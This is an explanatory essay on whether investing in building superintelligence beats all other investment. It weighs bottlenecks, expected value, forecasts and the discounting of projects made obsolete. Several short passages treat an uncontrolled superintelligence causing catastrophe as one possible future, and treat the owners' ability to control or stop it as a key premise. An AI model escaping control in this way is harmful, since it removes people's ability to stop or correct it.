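# Does investment in artificial superintelligence dominate all other investment?

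## The claim, and what would have to be true for it to hold

Artificial superintelligence means an AI system, or a collection of them, that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. The dominance claim is that investing in creating superintelligence is better than investing in anything else, so every spare dollar should go toward it. The argument is that if such a system could design any machine, find any cure and run any enterprise better than people can, then spending money on anything else seems to be a worse way of getting the same things. Both the idea of superintelligence and this argument are decades older than the companies now trying to build it.

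The claim requires a broad definition of investment, one that covers anything that uses resources now and is expected to bring a return later, such as a power plant, a vaccination campaign or a share in a software company. What counts as a return depends on the investor. A private investor, such as a pension saver or a fund, wants enough money back to make up for the risk. A society, acting mostly through its government, counts the benefits and harms to all its members, regardless of who put up the money. A charitable funder expects nothing for itself and wants to do the most good per dollar, so it has to consider what others are already funding. A laboratory that gave its cures away would be a very good investment for society but a poor one for its shareholders, and the dominance claim could likewise hold for one kind of investor and fail for another.

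The claim usually concerns capability spending, which is money that makes AI systems more powerful. This includes researchers' pay and capital expenditure, meaning spending on long-lived assets, here mainly chips and data centres. Some people who accept much of the argument would instead put their money into safety spending, which makes the systems more likely to be controllable and to pursue what people intend. Buying existing shares in an AI company doesn't directly fund either, because the money goes to the previous owner, not the company.

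### The argument and where it comes from

The strongest version of the claim starts from the premise that most of what investment produces depends on intelligence, because someone has to design the turbine, find the drug or plan the railway. A superintelligence would supply that intelligence cheaply, at a quality no human team could match. Designing AI systems is itself an intellectual task, so the system could also improve its successors, and what it could not do in its first year it might do soon after. Other investments therefore pay for early, expensive versions of things that superintelligence would later provide, while a dollar that helps to create superintelligence goes towards all of them. The builders may fail, but the payoff is so much larger than any other that even a modest chance of it is worth more than a near-certain power plant.

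The central step in the argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good defined this as a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Writers who quote the passage usually drop that proviso, as Gizmodo has pointed out, which makes the claim look unconditional. The claim is also only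 about inventing. Good did not write that people would no longer need to build things, and a reactor still has to be built after it is designed.

Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, had already put the case in terms of cost. He imagined a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, followed, at many times the expense, by one with that of a human baby. Spending a small percentage more would produce "the baby Newton and better". Its builders would educate this machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Medicine would then make giant strides every month. Good expected the project to be expensive, because the human cerebral cortex has some ten billion neurons with perhaps a hundred dendrites (the branches that receive signals) each, but judged that it would be "cheap at the price". This is in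 effect an investment argument, which weighs a large cost against a benefit so big that Good saw no need to calculate it.

Good's dates were less accurate. He guessed 1978 in the earlier essay, and in the later paper he thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century. He accepted that machines might reach a limit and be "merely fantastically useful" for jobs such as information retrieval, but he thought this unlikely.

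DeepMind, now part of Google, based its business plan on the same idea. In 2010 its co-founder Demis Hassabis pitched the company to venture capitalists as a plan to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else (McDowell, 2026). Solving intelligence meant building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that can reason about as well as an intelligent human. Hassabis later likened the effort to the Apollo programme, according to IBTimes UK. He said at Stanford in 2026 that by "everything else" he had specifically meant the big questions in science and medicine, although he now includes productivity and much besides. Taken alone, a plan to answer scientific questions gives little reason to stop investing in other things, such as roads.

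Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, applied this reasoning to investors' returns. Connie Loizos of TechCrunch interviewed him on stage in May 2019 (Mind Matters, 2021), when OpenAI, which began as a non-profit, had recently restructured so that it could raise billions. Altman said the company had no plans to make revenue and did not know when it might. He made "a soft promise to investors" (R&D World) that once OpenAI had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system to "figure out a way to generate an investment return for you". On this reasoning, the system would supply even the business model, so nobody would have to invest effort in finding one beforehand.

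OpenAI has since gained products to sell, including a $200-a-month subscription that was losing money when Digital Trends wrote about it, so its backers no longer depend on the promise alone. Altman told Stanford students in 2024 that he did not care whether OpenAI burned $500 million or $50 billion a year on the way to AGI, as long as it could find a way to pay the bills (Fortune, 2024). He expects the same kind of benefits that Good did. Digital Trends quotes him on superintelligent tools that could "massively increase abundance and prosperity", and PC Gamer on a world in which "we cure all diseases". Carl Benedikt Frey, who studies AI and work at Oxford and doubts the whole thesis, wrote in the Taipei Times that Good's thought experiment had become Silicon Valley's "secular gospel".

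In NFX's *The Case for Venture Capital in the Age of Superintelligence*, Omri Drory, a partner at the venture capital firm, writes that sophisticated investors who expect superintelligence perhaps as early as 2027 are asking what to fund "when AI will solve everything". If AI can cure cancer, why back a biotechnology company? Drory answers that they should keep backing such companies, because these will determine which problems a superintelligence is pointed at. The investors' question covers only half of the dominance claim, since it gives a reason to avoid biotechnology but not yet a reason to expect AI shares to pay off.

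In politics, the argument appears mostly in its opponents' accounts. In *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?*, Donovan (2025), a former White House science official, describes advocates in Washington and Silicon Valley who hold that society is not organised to solve problems such as climate change. They conclude that it should bet on unconstrained investment in AI, which will solve those problems later. Donovan thinks this reasoning starves real research of money. He attributes it to "many superintelligence proponents" without naming any, so the wording is a critic's. Still, the argument would clearly support cutting the climate budget and spending the money on AI.

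Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk, makes a philanthropic version of the dominance argument, in which the money goes to AI safety. Issawiki's *AI will solve everything argument against AI safety* quotes his reason for working on AI safety ahead of biological threats: fixing the AI risk would give people very powerful AI systems with which to fix the biological risk too, whereas fixing the biological risk would leave the AI risk in place. Tallinn adds that an expected-value calculation might, on some assumptions, favour pressing ahead even at the risk of killing everyone. He does not believe that argument, but would not give it a probability of zero.

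### Three meanings of "dominates"

These people mean different things when they rank superintelligence above other uses of money. The most demanding sense is outcome-by-outcome dominance, in which investing in superintelligence does at least as well as the alternative in every possible future, and better in at least one. An investor who could establish this would not need to forecast which future will happen, because the superintelligence option would never do worse.

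However, this reasoning is reliable only if the investment choice doesn't change how likely each future is. A pension saver's few thousand dollars will hardly affect whether superintelligence arrives, but a government's hundreds of billions might. In that case, the government is partly choosing which future will happen.

A weaker sense is dominance in expected value, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. With pᵢ for the probability of future i, superintelligence wins if

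p₁a₁ + p₂a₂ + … > p₁b₁ + p₂b₂ + …

If the choice affects how likely each future is, each side of the inequality needs its own probabilities. An option can be much worse than the alternative in most futures and still pass this test, as long as it is better by enough in the others. But someone now has to supply the probabilities and the values.

Both of these compare whole projects. An investor deciding where to put a dollar needs the marginal return, which is what one more dollar adds. Suppose, with invented figures, that spending a trillion dollars gives a society a 50% chance of a prize worth $100 trillion. On average, each dollar has bought $50 of expected value. If the next billion dollars raises the chance by only 0.0005 percentage points, it adds $500 million of expected value, or 50 cents per dollar, and society would do better to keep the money. So a project can be the best anyone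 has ever funded and still be a poor use of the next dollar. The advice to invest all spare money is a stronger claim still, because it requires every spare dollar, including the last, to beat every alternative.

### Four futures

Suppose an investor must put a sum of money into either superintelligence or something ordinary, such as a power plant or a vaccine programme, and counts returns over a fixed period, say thirty years. Four possible futures cover the cases that matter.

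| Future | Superintelligence spending | Power plant or vaccine programme |
|---|---|---|
| No superintelligence within the horizon | Misses its aim; leaves chips, data centres and whatever lesser AI products came out of the effort | Full return: decades of electricity, or infections prevented |
| It arrives, works and pays investors | Very large return to investors and very large benefit to society | Normal return until the arrival; possibly redundant afterwards |
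| It arrives and works but does not pay them | Very large benefit to society; investors lose much or all of their stake | Normal return until the arrival; possibly redundant afterwards |
| It arrives and causes a catastrophe | No lasting return, and the money helped to bring the catastrophe about | Normal return until the catastrophe |

The top row alone rules out outcome-by-outcome dominance. If no superintelligence comes, the town that built a power plant has electricity, while the town that put the same money into superintelligence has a stake in a failed project. A defender can reply that the effort would produce useful products along the way, much as Good expected of machines that hit a ceiling. It probably would, but those products would have to outperform the best power plant, the best vaccine programme and everything else as ordinary AI. That would be an argument for buying ordinary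 AI, which is different from the argument about a machine that solves everything.

The catastrophe row also counts against dominance, at least for a society or a charitable funder, because the vaccine programme saved lives before the disaster and did nothing to cause it. In the row where superintelligence works but doesn't pay its investors, a society or a charitable funder still gets nearly everything it hoped for, while a private investor loses the stake and enjoys the general abundance on the same terms as a neighbour who bought shares in a power company.

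So the claim has to rest on expected value, which depends on the probabilities and payoffs. Suppose a private investor gives these futures, in the order of the table, probabilities of 50, 20, 20 and 10 per cent. A dollar in the power plant returns $2 in every future except the catastrophe, where it returns nothing, so its expected return is $1.80. A dollar in superintelligence returns 50 cents from by-products if no superintelligence comes, $20 if it works and pays, and nothing otherwise, so its expected return is $4.25. Superintelligence is the better investment here, although it beats the power plant in only one of the four futures. If the $20 payoff were $5, its expected return would fall to $1.25 and the power plant would be better. The break-even payoff is $7.75. All these figures are made up, and real ones are hard to find, which is a reason to look at what determines them. Avoiding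 this difficulty by assuming an enormous payoff is much like Pascal's reasoning in his wager on the existence of God.

### What the expected-value version needs

Eight premises connect the claim that superintelligence would be valuable to the conclusion that a particular dollar should go towards it. Most of them are matters of degree, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another. For example, a more valuable outcome can make up for a smaller chance of reaching it. But a private investor's payoff is the value that superintelligence creates multiplied by the share that reaches investors, so if that share is zero, the investor gets nothing however much value is created.

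1. A superintelligence would replace what other investments produce, cheaply enough to make them redundant. For this to hold, no bottleneck can stand in the way, a bottleneck being an input that stays scarce and limits output however plentiful the others become.

2. It would arrive soon enough that the returns other investments yield in the meantime do not tip the balance. A vaccine programme that prevents deaths next year has done its work whether superintelligence comes in five years or in fifty.

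3. It is reasonable to rank options by multiplying a very large prize by an uncertain and possibly small chance of winning it. The four-futures sum takes this method for granted.

4. The next dollar still makes enough difference, by raising the chance of success or bringing it forward, after everything that others are already spending.

5. Those who pay receive enough of the value. Economists call this value capture, the share of the value an innovation creates that goes to those who paid for it. A private investor cannot do without this premise. A society can, provided that the benefits reach its members, and a charitable funder asks only that they reach the people it wants to help.

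6. The owners would have control of the system, meaning the ability to have it do what they intend, including to stop it. Good's proviso was a version of this premise, and Altman's promise assumes it silently, since a system that is asked to earn a return has to comply. Alignment, the property of pursuing what developers or users intend, is one route to control. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion*, made the whole value of the prize turn on the point: a controlled intelligence explosion would benefit humanity enormously, and an uncontrolled one could destroy everything people value.

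7. The harm in the catastrophic future, weighted by its probability, does not outweigh the gains elsewhere, and additional capability spending does not make that future so much more likely that the dollar does net damage. This matters most to a society or a charitable funder, because a private investor's financial loss stops at the stake.

8. An extra dollar is worth enough in the futures where superintelligence pays. Risk aversion means valuing an extra dollar less the richer one is, so that a gamble is worth less than its average payoff. An investor who feels this way, and who expects a working superintelligence to make nearly everyone rich, would collect the winnings at a time when more money adds little, having given up returns in the futures where it would have added a great deal.

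## Whether a superintelligence would replace what other investments produce

Two inputs are substitutes if having more of one reduces the need for the other, as gas heating reduces the need for coal. They are complements if each is worth more when the other is plentiful, as with cars and roads. The redundancy premise treats superintelligence as a substitute for nearly everything. Even Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the companies trying to build such systems, rejects the idea that superior intelligence would solve every problem almost at once. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he points out that an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. In economists' terms, the marginal return to pilots is low. Amodei suggests considering the "marginal returns to intelligence" in the same way, meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon.

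### A ceiling on output

Economists often describe how inputs combine with a constant-elasticity production function:

Y = [aX^ρ + (1−a)Z^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is output, X is the work that AI can do, and Z is everything else that production needs, such as laboratories, electricity, land and hands-on work. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much X counts relative to Z, and ρ sets how easily X and Z can replace each other. If ρ is 1, they are perfect substitutes, and output rises without limit as X grows, even if Z is fixed. If ρ is below 0, they are complements, and output has a ceiling when Z is fixed, however much X grows. Many papers instead give the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ), which measures how readily producers switch between inputs when relative prices change. It is below 1 when ρ is negative.

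Output has a ceiling because ρ is negative, so X^ρ shrinks towards zero as X grows. The first term in the brackets then vanishes, and output approaches (1−a)^(1/ρ) × Z. Once output is close to that limit, making the AI a million times more productive barely raises it.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, uses a default ρ of −0.65 in the economic model it presents in *GATE* (2025). Suppose X and Z both start at 1, which makes output 1, and Z stays at 1. If half of the weight is on AI work, ten times as much of that work raises output to 2.1, a hundred times as much raises it to 2.7, and an unlimited amount raises it to a ceiling of about 2.9. The ceiling is about 35 with 90% of the weight on AI work and about 1,200 with 99%, so increasing the weight from 90% to 99% raises the ceiling far more than increasing it from zero to 90% does.

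Holding Z fixed is too pessimistic, though, because people can move from the tasks AI takes over to the tasks that remain. *GATE* assumes by default that they do so at once and without cost. If AI takes over half of all tasks, this doubles the labour on each remaining task and so doubles the ceiling, from 2.9 to 5.8. At 90%, each remaining task gets ten times the labour and the ceiling rises from 35 to about 345. At 99%, it rises from 1,200 to about 119,000. Capital can also move, if investors build laboratories instead of offices.

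This has limits, since an accountant may need years to become an electrician, and no amount of labour adds land. The model's other setting allows no movement between tasks, and reality is presumably somewhere in between. The figures also cover only labour tasks. Output in the model needs buildings and machines too, so it would rise by less until someone had built more of them.

### How strong the bottlenecks are

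Epoch's model treats AI systems as "digital workers" whose number can grow much faster than the human population. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that with the model's default settings, the world economy can grow by more than 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% a year, which they call explosive, requires AI that can do 50–70% of tasks. By comparison, the US economy has grown by roughly 2% a year for 150 years.

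Growth of 20% a year is compatible with a ceiling. Five years at that rate multiplies output by about 2.5, which is roughly the ceiling on labour tasks when AI does 30% of them and people move freely. For growth to continue at that rate, AI has to do a larger share of the tasks, as it does in the simulations.

Potlogea and Ho had expected bottlenecks to slow the model down more than this, so they added three obstacles. AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors are unsure how much AI will be able to automate, and displaced workers cannot change tasks. With all three, growth was still 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks. They do not believe the model's dates, and call its default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. They also acknowledge that the model leaves out the slow spread of new technology and the robots that manual work would require.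 The omission of land and natural resources matters more for the redundancy premise. *GATE* has a term for them, but its default weight is zero, so the headline results assume that they never run short.

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford, expect much stronger bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3, about half of the value implied by Epoch's default. They then ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of the economy and nothing else changed. Output would be multiplied by

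(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

which is the earlier ceiling written with σ, since a equals the share of income spent on AI work at the starting point. Software makes up about 2% of American output, so infinitely productive software would add about 2% if the elasticity were 0.5, and less if it were 0.3. Cognitive work that people could do remotely might make up a third of output. Infinite productivity there would add only 18%.

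The ceilings below come from applying both elasticities to the same shares.

| Share of work AI can do | GATE's ρ of −0.65, nobody moves | GATE's ρ of −0.65, people move freely | Elasticity of 0.3, nobody moves | Elasticity of 0.3, people move freely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.9 | 5.8 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 35 | 345 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 99% | 1,200 | 119,000 | 7.2 | 720 |

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the gap between the two camps' growth forecasts to how seriously they take these weak links. The table supports this, since its estimates of output at 90% automation range from less than three times today's level to several hundred times.

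Epoch's default elasticity is the middle of a range based on estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for the whole economy. Jones and Tonetti rely on studies of how easily capital replaces labour, including a literature survey that favours 0.3. They argue that even these studies overstate how easily one task replaces another, because firms also change which tasks they give to machines over time, which makes capital and labour look more interchangeable than the tasks are. If that is right, Epoch's default is too high. Jones and Tonetti also cite business spending on computers. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from around 4.3% during the dot-com boom to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms should have spent a growing share of their money on it as it became cheaper.

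Jones and Tonetti also simulate the coming decades. If automation continues as it has in American business since 1950, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than on the existing trend. We can learn little about superintelligence from this, because the simulation assumes that nothing like it arrives. In their other simulation, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The model no longer describes anything real once income is infinite, but the timing is informative, because growth explodes only when machines take over the last essential tasks.

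I think the history of computing is a weaker guide than these results suggest. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive, because they must still decide which hypothesis to test or which matrix to invert. A superintelligence would also make those decisions, which would remove the bottlenecks that consist of thinking. What matters then is how many other bottlenecks there are.

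In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025), the neuroscientist Kording and the economist Marinescu divide production into an intelligence sector, where AI may eventually do everything, and a physical sector, where machines replace people much more slowly. Surgery and classroom teaching belong to the physical sector because they need a physical presence, however much thought they take. Kording and Marinescu use "saturation" to mean the point beyond which extra intelligence adds nothing. Kording gave Penn Today the example of restacking a pile of books. A cleverer person might find a faster way, but hands still need a minimum time to move the books.

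The two sectors also grow at very different speeds. By Kording and Marinescu's figures, the price of a given AI task halves about every six months, while the capital used by American businesses grew by 3.4% a year between 1987 and 2024. The average price of an industrial robot fell from over $100,000 to about $20,000 in thirty years, and the decline is slowing.

Some of their evidence for saturation is weaker. They note that the highest earners score slightly lower on cognitive tests than those just below them, and that generative AI saved American workers only 1.4% of their time in late 2024. Neither fact shows what a system far beyond human ability could do, and 2024 chatbots are a poor guide even to the AI of 2026. Their conclusion also depends on the two sectors being complements. Where a virtual product can replace a physical one, as a video call can replace a flight, more AI keeps raising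 output without reaching a ceiling.

A defender of the redundancy premise can answer that a superintelligence would design better robots, which would then do the physical work too. If they did all of it, the economy would resemble the fully automated version of Jones and Tonetti's model, in which human labour no longer limits output, and output depends on the amount of capital and how productive it is. The robots, factories and power supply would still have to be built, so physical investment matters a great deal even in the case most favourable to superintelligence.

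### Proofs and drug trials in 2026

Few fields need as little besides intelligence as mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had produced with the company's Claude model. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Two independent groups confirmed it the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, which also reports that hundreds of long-standing problems have been solved with AI since September.

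Medicine moved more slowly. On 9 September 2026 Insilico Medicine (2026) gave the first patient rentosertib in a Phase 3 trial, the large test that normally precedes approval. The company used generative AI to discover and develop the drug, which is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a progressive scarring of the lungs. It also used AI to pick the drug's target, a protein nobody had previously linked to fibrosis. The trial is due to enrol 320 patients at 47 centres in China and treat each for 52 weeks. Its lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well, but the drug may still fail.

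Amodei's essay helps explain the difference by listing five things that can hold intelligence back: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex or chaotic to predict, constraints from people and their laws, and the laws of physics. Hardly any of these apply to a proof in Lean, because it needs no experiments and a computer can check it. Most of them apply to the drug trial. Patients have to take the drug for a year before anyone knows its effects over that time, and no one can yet predict those effects from the chemistry.

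Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* suggests that the skill behind the Riemann proof may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding. Even if it did, the trial would be slow.

It is less clear how long such delays would last. Treatment accounts for only one of the three to four years, and better organisation might shorten the recruitment, analysis and review that presumably take up much of the rest. Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around many limits over time, for example by replacing animal experiments with new laboratory methods or by improving the trial system. He also thinks more and better researchers could make the major discoveries in biology at least ten times faster. Scientists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of a bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.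 A superintelligence might have realised this at once. This is a good reason to expect large gains in medicine, though not immediately or without laboratories.

Carl Benedikt Frey adds a bottleneck that is harder to measure. In Arab News' *Will artificial general intelligence really be the 'last invention'?*, he argues that much useful knowledge exists only in the habits of people who work together. Several countries sent delegations to Henry Ford's factories because they could not learn his production methods from blueprints. Frey doubts that companies could capture such knowledge by putting cameras and microphones everywhere, since workers might not cooperate and privacy law would restrict the recording. However, people acquire such knowledge by practice, and a superintelligence running its own factories might do the same. Frey's argument seems to support a delay better than a permanent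 limit.

### What happens to other investments

Research is the clearest case of an investment that superintelligence could make redundant. Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI, and another mathematician announced it within hours of Alpöge's, Understanding AI reports. Mathematicians are still checking the draft. It may offer a better explanation than 17 million lines of code do, but anyone who had funded it just to find out whether the hypothesis was true would now have gained little. The same could happen to a company that sells software designs or lists of promising drug targets. The venture investors who wondered whether to keep backing biotechnology would need to look at what each company owns, because ideas for molecules would lose much of their value, while a factory licensed to make medicines probably would not.

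Other assets would become more valuable. In the production function with half of the weight on AI work, a small increase in either AI work (X) or the other input (Z) initially raises output by half the size of the increase. Once AI work is unlimited, a small increase in Z raises output by 2.9 times its size, so Z, now the scarce input, is nearly six times as valuable at the margin. Extra AI work becomes less valuable, and when X reaches 100, one more unit adds only about a thousandth of a unit of output.

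Power stations, laboratories and clinical trial capacity are plausible examples of Z. Insilico Medicine had nominated nine new drug candidates in 2026 by late August, and every candidate that reaches human trials will need patients, doctors and clinics. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) expects energy, land, minerals, computing infrastructure and trusted institutions to remain scarce even when intelligence is abundant. Data could be another example. Amodei observes that particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them, so superintelligence might not help them much until someone built a bigger accelerator. A health study that has followed the same people for forty years would also be hard to replace, because repeating it would take another forty.

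If superintelligence works, a power plant might earn more after it arrives than before, at least for some years. The investment would still be risky, because the superintelligence could also design a much cheaper kind of plant that the old one couldn't compete with. The site, the grid connection and the permits would probably keep their value better than the turbine.

Other investments can prevent losses that no later invention could reverse. Insilico estimates that about five million people have idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis and that their median survival is three to four years, which is also how long approval of rentosertib should take. On those figures, about half of the patients diagnosed when the trial began will have died by the time they could get the drug. Even a perfect cure in 2040 would not help them, but money spent on treating or preventing disease now can save people who would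 otherwise die waiting. Conservation can also prevent irreversible losses. A superintelligence might reconstruct something like an extinct animal if someone had preserved its DNA, but it could not recover a species that nobody had recorded.

Abundance also cannot supply positional goods, which people value because others lack them. A painting has only one original, and a bay has room for only so many houses. If superintelligence made everyone richer, people would have more money to bid for these goods, so a private investor might profit by buying them now. Society would gain much less, since each person who buys a house keeps someone else out of it. A charitable funder has little reason to buy such goods, but has a strong reason to care about the patients and the species.

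## Investments that pay off before superintelligence arrives

An investment that superintelligence will make redundant still earns something until then. How much it earns depends on when superintelligence arrives, which nobody knows, but an investor can use even rough probabilities for the arrival date to estimate how much of a project's value would be lost on average. That loss is far smaller for a project that pays off within three years than for one that pays off over fifty.

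### What an uncertain date does to a project's value

People usually value a dollar next year less than a dollar now, and the discount rate r measures how much less. A project that yields a benefit b every year forever is worth b/r. At a discount rate of 4%, $1 a year is worth $25, because $25 invested at 4% would pay $1 a year.

Now add a yearly chance h that superintelligence makes the project obsolete, after which the benefit stops. The chance that the project is still useful after t years is e^(−ht), where e is about 2.718, and discounting multiplies that year's benefit by e^(−rt). Adding up all the years gives a value of

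b/(r+h)

so the chance of obsolescence has the same effect as a higher discount rate. If h is 10%, the project that was worth $25 is worth $7.14, a loss of 71%.

For a project that would only have lasted n years anyway, the value is

b × (1 − e^(−(r+h)n)) / (r+h)

An insecticide-treated bed net protects against malaria-carrying mosquitoes for about three years. If that protection is worth $1 a year, the net is worth $2.83 without superintelligence and $2.45 with it, a loss of only 13%. A ten-year project loses 35% of its value, and a thirty-year project loses 60%.

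This can change which project is better. Suppose a town can afford either a flood wall that yields $1 a year for ever or a clinic programme that yields $5 a year for three years. Without superintelligence, the wall is worth $25 and the programme about $14. With h at 10%, the wall is worth $7 and the programme $12. The programme becomes the better investment once h passes about 3.4%. Expecting superintelligence to arrive early is therefore a reason to move money from slow projects to quick ones, though the quick ones keep most of their value.

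Some funders don't discount at all, because they think a life saved in 2040 matters as much as one saved today. If r is zero, a permanent project is worth b/h, which is ten years of benefits if h is 10%. The bed net still loses only about 14% of its value.

The formula undervalues many projects because it assumes that they become worthless on the day superintelligence arrives. If turning the system's designs into working replacements took five years, the permanent project would lose 58% of its value instead of 71%, and a bed net hung today would lose nothing, since it would wear out first. Medical replacements could well take that long, since Insilico's lung drug needs three to four years for its last trial and approval alone. Some assets, such as a power plant's grid connection, may gain value when intelligence becomes cheap. For those, h should include only the arrivals that would make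 the asset redundant. It should also include catastrophes, which would end a project's benefits too.

### What forecasters expected in late 2026

If a forecast gives a probability P that superintelligence will arrive within T years, and the chance is the same every year, then the yearly chance is h = −ln(1−P)/T, where ln is the natural logarithm. Most published forecasts are about AI that matches or beats the best human experts. This is a slightly lower bar than superintelligence, so these forecasts give values of h that are somewhat too high.

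In early 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have guessed that AI as good as the best experts in every field was at least most of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected it by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. He changed his mind mainly because he watched AI go from failing at four-digit addition to solving famous open problems within about three years. He thinks AI research rewards the same combination of persistence and wide knowledge as those problems, and that automating it would compress many years of progress into one.

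Two weeks later Patel brought together two researchers who disagree about this. According to Patel's summary in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts it above 50%. Erdil doubts that AI systems could keep improving themselves for long on a fixed supply of chips and data. In the conversation, Erdil put the chance at 10–20% over three years, which makes h between 4% and 7%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Patel's earlier interview with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu opened with a chapter headed "AGI will take another 3 decades", so Erdil's forecast has moved closer too.

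*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from Kokotajlo's group, gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028 if nobody deliberately slows development.

The table applies these forecasts to the two projects above, with r at 4%. Patel attached no probability to 2030, so that row assumes a 50% chance by the end of 2030. The first row uses an invented sceptic's forecast.

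| Forecast | Yearly chance h | Loss on a permanent project | Loss on a three-year project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic: even odds by 2060 | 2% | 34% | 3% |
| Erdil: even odds of full automation by 2040 | 5% | 56% | 7% |
| Erdil: 20% before 2029 | 11% | 73% | 14% |
| Patel: even odds by the end of 2030 | 17% | 81% | 21% |
| Kokotajlo: 50% before 2029 | 33% | 89% | 36% |
| Lifland and colleagues: 35–65% before 2028 | 38–92% | 90–96% | 40–65% |

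Even at the most extreme figure, the bed net keeps about a third of its value.

The shortest forecasts rely heavily on one report. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in earlier years, and guessed that AI had caused roughly 80% of the speed-up. Eli Lifland's median forecast for when AI could replace a company's human researchers then moved from about 2030 to 2027, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz puts the chance of such a system in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), so outsiders cannot check it.

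The sceptic Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts with records of how OpenAI and Google staff use AI. Many forecasts extrapolate from benchmarks of how long a task, measured in human working time, AI can complete reliably. Naam finds that this length grew much more slowly inside OpenAI between June and October than the forecasts implied, because real work is messier than a test. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas add that each unit of AI progress has been costing more than the last. Neither objection rules out rapid progress, because AI may get faster at research more quickly than advances get harder. Anthropic has published less of this kind of data than OpenAI, so sceptics and those who expect rapid progress are partly arguing about different companies.

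An investor who cannot tell who is right should value a project under each forecast and average the results, rather than average the values of h. Suppose Kokotajlo's 33% and the sceptic's 2% are equally likely. A permanent project is worth 2.7 years of benefits if Kokotajlo is right and 16.7 if the sceptic is, for an average of 9.7. Using the average h of 17.5% would put its worth at only 4.7 years. Long projects are therefore worth more under uncertainty than they would be at the average h, because they are worth so much if superintelligence arrives late.

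### When it pays to wait

The formula gives the value of a project that starts now, but someone who expects superintelligence soon may prefer not to start and to let the superintelligence do the work later. Space travel poses a similar problem. In *Interstellar Travel* (2006), Andrew Kennedy asks when a crew should leave for Barnard's Star, six light years away, if ships keep getting faster. A later ship will overtake a crew that leaves too early, which gives everyone a reason to stay at home. Kennedy calls this an incentive trap and resolves it with what he calls the wait calculation.

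If the trip would take T years today and speeds grow at a rate g, a crew that waits w years arrives after

w + T × e^(−gw)

years. Waiting one more year costs a year and shortens the trip by g times its current length. So the crew should wait as long as the trip takes more than 1/g years, and leave when it takes exactly that. With economic growth of 1.4% a year, the best departure is about 635 years away and the journey then takes 145 years, in a passage that Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes from Kennedy. Those figures match the rule if speed grows by 0.7% a year, which is about what 1.4% growth in available energy would allow, since the energy of a moving ship rises with the square of its speed.

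Faster growth shortens the wait. *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* (Heller, 2017) uses speed growth of 4.72% a year. At that rate, under the simple rule, it is better to leave once a trip takes less than about 22 years. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, 1999) applies the same reasoning to computers whose power per dollar doubles every 18 months. In that case, waiting is better for any calculation that would take more than about 26 months on today's machine.

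In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) accept that searching for drug candidates by hand today has limited upside if AI will soon make drug discovery dramatically faster.

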